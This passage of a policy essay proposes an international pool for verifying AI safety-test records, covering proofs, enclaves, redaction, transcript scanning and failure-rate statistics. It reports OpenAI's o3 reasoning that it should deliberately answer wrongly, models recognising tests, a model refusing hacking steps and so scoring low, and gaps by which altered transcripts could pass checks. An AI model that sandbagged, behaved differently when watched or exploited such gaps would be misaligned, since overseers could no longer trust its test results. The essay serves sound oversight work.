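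Mathematical proofs could remove the need to trust a manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes a system in which a developer publishes a sealed commitment to its model. Each answer then comes with a proof that the committed model produced it, and the proof does not reveal the model or its hidden reasoning. Making a proof for a very small model took about seven and a half minutes on a graphics chip. Checking a proof can take a hundredth of a second on an ordinary processor.

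But Song designed the system to catch companies that save money by secretly using a cheaper model. It checks a random sample of the computation, and with the default settings it would accept an answer even if almost half of the text had been replaced. A developer hiding a dangerous act might need to change only a few lines of a transcript. Proofs with stricter settings require much more computation and could still miss some small changes, so for now an enclave seems the better tool for safety records.

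### Running the test again

A member state could also repeat part of a test through the developer's online service and compare the results. If the true failure rate were 1%, 299 trials would have a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. At the average price Kapoor and colleagues paid, the 299 trials would cost about $550. To confirm the developer's bound of 0.3% independently, the state would need about 1,000 trials without a failure.

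Some tests are far more expensive. Kapoor and colleagues decided not to run one model on a set of web tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Tests of dangerous abilities may also need the developer to switch off its safety filters, which it is unlikely to do for every member without supervision. The pool could provide a controlled connection and record each state's session so that any member could see what the others had asked.

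A different result would not prove that the developer had lied. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without telling users. Scher and Thiergart add that developers often change a model between outside testing and release. The state would need the hash of the model it had tested, because otherwise it might be comparing two different models.

National teams could practise on open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. A team could run a test, publish the record with a few falsified transcripts, and see whether teams in other countries noticed them. This would be the equivalent of the CTBTO's preparedness exercises. It would measure how well the teams check evidence, but reveal little about the risks of a closed model.

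### Secrets, dangerous material and spoiled tests

Some transcripts would be too dangerous to copy to every government. The pool could still give all members the same right to examine them.

| Material | How any member could use it |
|---|---|
| Register of runs, scoring rules and statistics | Download |
| Ordinary transcripts | Download, with passwords and personal data removed |
| Transcripts on biology or cyberattacks | Read in a secure room, with no copying |
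| Model files and questions still in use | Test inside an enclave, with only the results released |

Kirgis and colleagues also recommend combining redaction with controlled access. The pool could do the same, as long as each record had the same level of protection for every member. A committee of members' experts, not the developer, should set that level. Even the most sensitive run would stay in the public register.

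In the reading room, a state's analysts could run their own search program across all the transcripts and take away the counts after a security check. This would prevent bulk copying, but a skilled visitor could still memorise a short method for getting round a safeguard. Perhaps a few records should be closed to all governments, including the developer's own.

Even ordinary records would need redaction. *Soei* (2026) examined 45 of one programmer's sessions with AI agents and found what looked like passwords or access keys in 16. The agents had repeated the secrets in their own messages. A filter that ran before storage left none in the cleaned record. In a safety test, however, a stolen password might be evidence of a dangerous act, so the pool should keep a sealed original, with its hash in the register, to let authorised analysts check what the filter had removed.

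Trade secrets are harder to protect in a transcript. A model's reasoning may reveal how its developer trained it, and a rival could train its own model on a large enough archive. Removing the reasoning would protect the developer but also remove evidence that Britain's AI Security Institute considered crucial in the Mythos 5 case. The reading room seems a reasonable compromise, because its few visitors could take away only what they remembered, and a rival would struggle to train a model on that.

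Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence that about half of the 31 models it examined had been trained on leaked test questions. To prevent this, the pool could keep questions secret while a test was in use and release them when it was retired. Until then, members would have to rely on the enclave's results or bring their own questions, as Singapore did. Bringing their own questions would let them test a model again, whereas members of the test-ban treaty can't have an explosion repeated to get a better recording.

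### Who would read the records

Agents now produce far more text than a ministry could read. *Transect* (2026) describes one test run with 131 agent sessions and 922 recorded uses of shared files. To find out which agent was responsible for something, an analyst would have to trace instructions and files from one session to another.

AI can do much of the searching through transcripts. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), written by a group that included people from the British and American government institutes and METR, explains how to do it with free software. In its main example, a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. A few transcripts showed that it had sometimes refused to continue because a step was "too dangerous". A search for words such as "sorry" missed many other refusals, so the researchers used an AI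 scanner that could recognise refusals in different wording. A government that saw only the low score might have concluded that the model couldn't hack, when in some cases it had refused to.

Suppose 10 of 10,000 transcripts contain a dangerous act, and a scanner catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless transcripts. It would flag nine dangerous transcripts and about 100 harmless ones. A small team could read all the flagged transcripts in a week or two, but it would miss the tenth dangerous one. If the scanner caught only half of the dangerous transcripts, the team would miss five and might never realise it.

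Each team would therefore need to test its scanner on transcripts that people had already classified, preferably ones it had not used to develop the scanner. Ideally, the scanner would also come from a different company than the one under examination. Neighbouring countries could share a team, as they could share a nuclear data centre. The archive would also save them money, since Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

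### Models that recognise tests, and models that stay in-house

Transcripts can sometimes reveal problems that scores would not, such as a model recognising that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a safety test whose error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". This let models recognise the test, and researchers noticed only later. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly because doing too well would bring a penalty.

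A model that recognised a test without writing that down would leave no such clue. Incident logs from ordinary use would help, because the model would have less reason to think it was being watched. The logs would be incomplete, since a developer can log only what it notices, but a serious incident in real use could overturn a finding based on thousands of clean tests.

Unreleased models are a bigger gap, because a state can't repeat a test on a model that the developer offers only to its own staff. The members could require developers to register tests of powerful internal models and make those models available in an enclave. Without such a rule, the pool would have the least information about the strongest models, and members would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and Thiergart expect models used only inside a company to be harder to monitor.

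### A correct report, a good test and a safe model

Suppose the pool worked perfectly, and every member agreed that the developer had run all 1,000 trials honestly and scored them correctly. They would know that the report was accurate, but not yet whether the test could find the danger.

One way to find out is to try the same test on a model that is known to be dangerous. Kaur points out that developers often build such models but almost never report how often the test catches them. Suppose a team of expert attackers would get harmful help from a dangerous model 90% of the time and from an acceptable one 10% of the time. If the team fails against a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were:

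(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If the attackers would succeed against an acceptable model 85% of the time, the same failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A developer that reported only the 90% figure would make the two tests look equally good. The pool should therefore include results for both dangerous and acceptable reference models, as seismologists compare a suspicious event with known explosions and earthquakes.

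Scher and Thiergart regard proving that a test is genuine as mostly a set of narrow technical problems, and designing tests that measure the right thing as a long-term scientific task. Sharing transcripts would help with test design because outsiders could find faults like those in the airline test, but they would still have to work out what to test for.

A good test result can still leave a serious risk. At a failure rate of 0.3%, a model that carried out a million similar tasks would do something dangerous about 3,000 times. To lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million, the developer would need roughly three million trials without a failure. As Kaur argues, no test of a realistic size is enough for very rare disasters, and governments need other kinds of evidence.

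The bound also applies only to situations like those in the test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found little similarity. The harmful prompts may be closer to what real attackers type, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

Whether a model is safe enough depends on what a country wants to use it for, so two governments could accept every number in the pool and still make different decisions. A failure rate somewhere below 0.3% might be acceptable for a model that drafts letters for a clerk to check, but not for one that controls a water supply.
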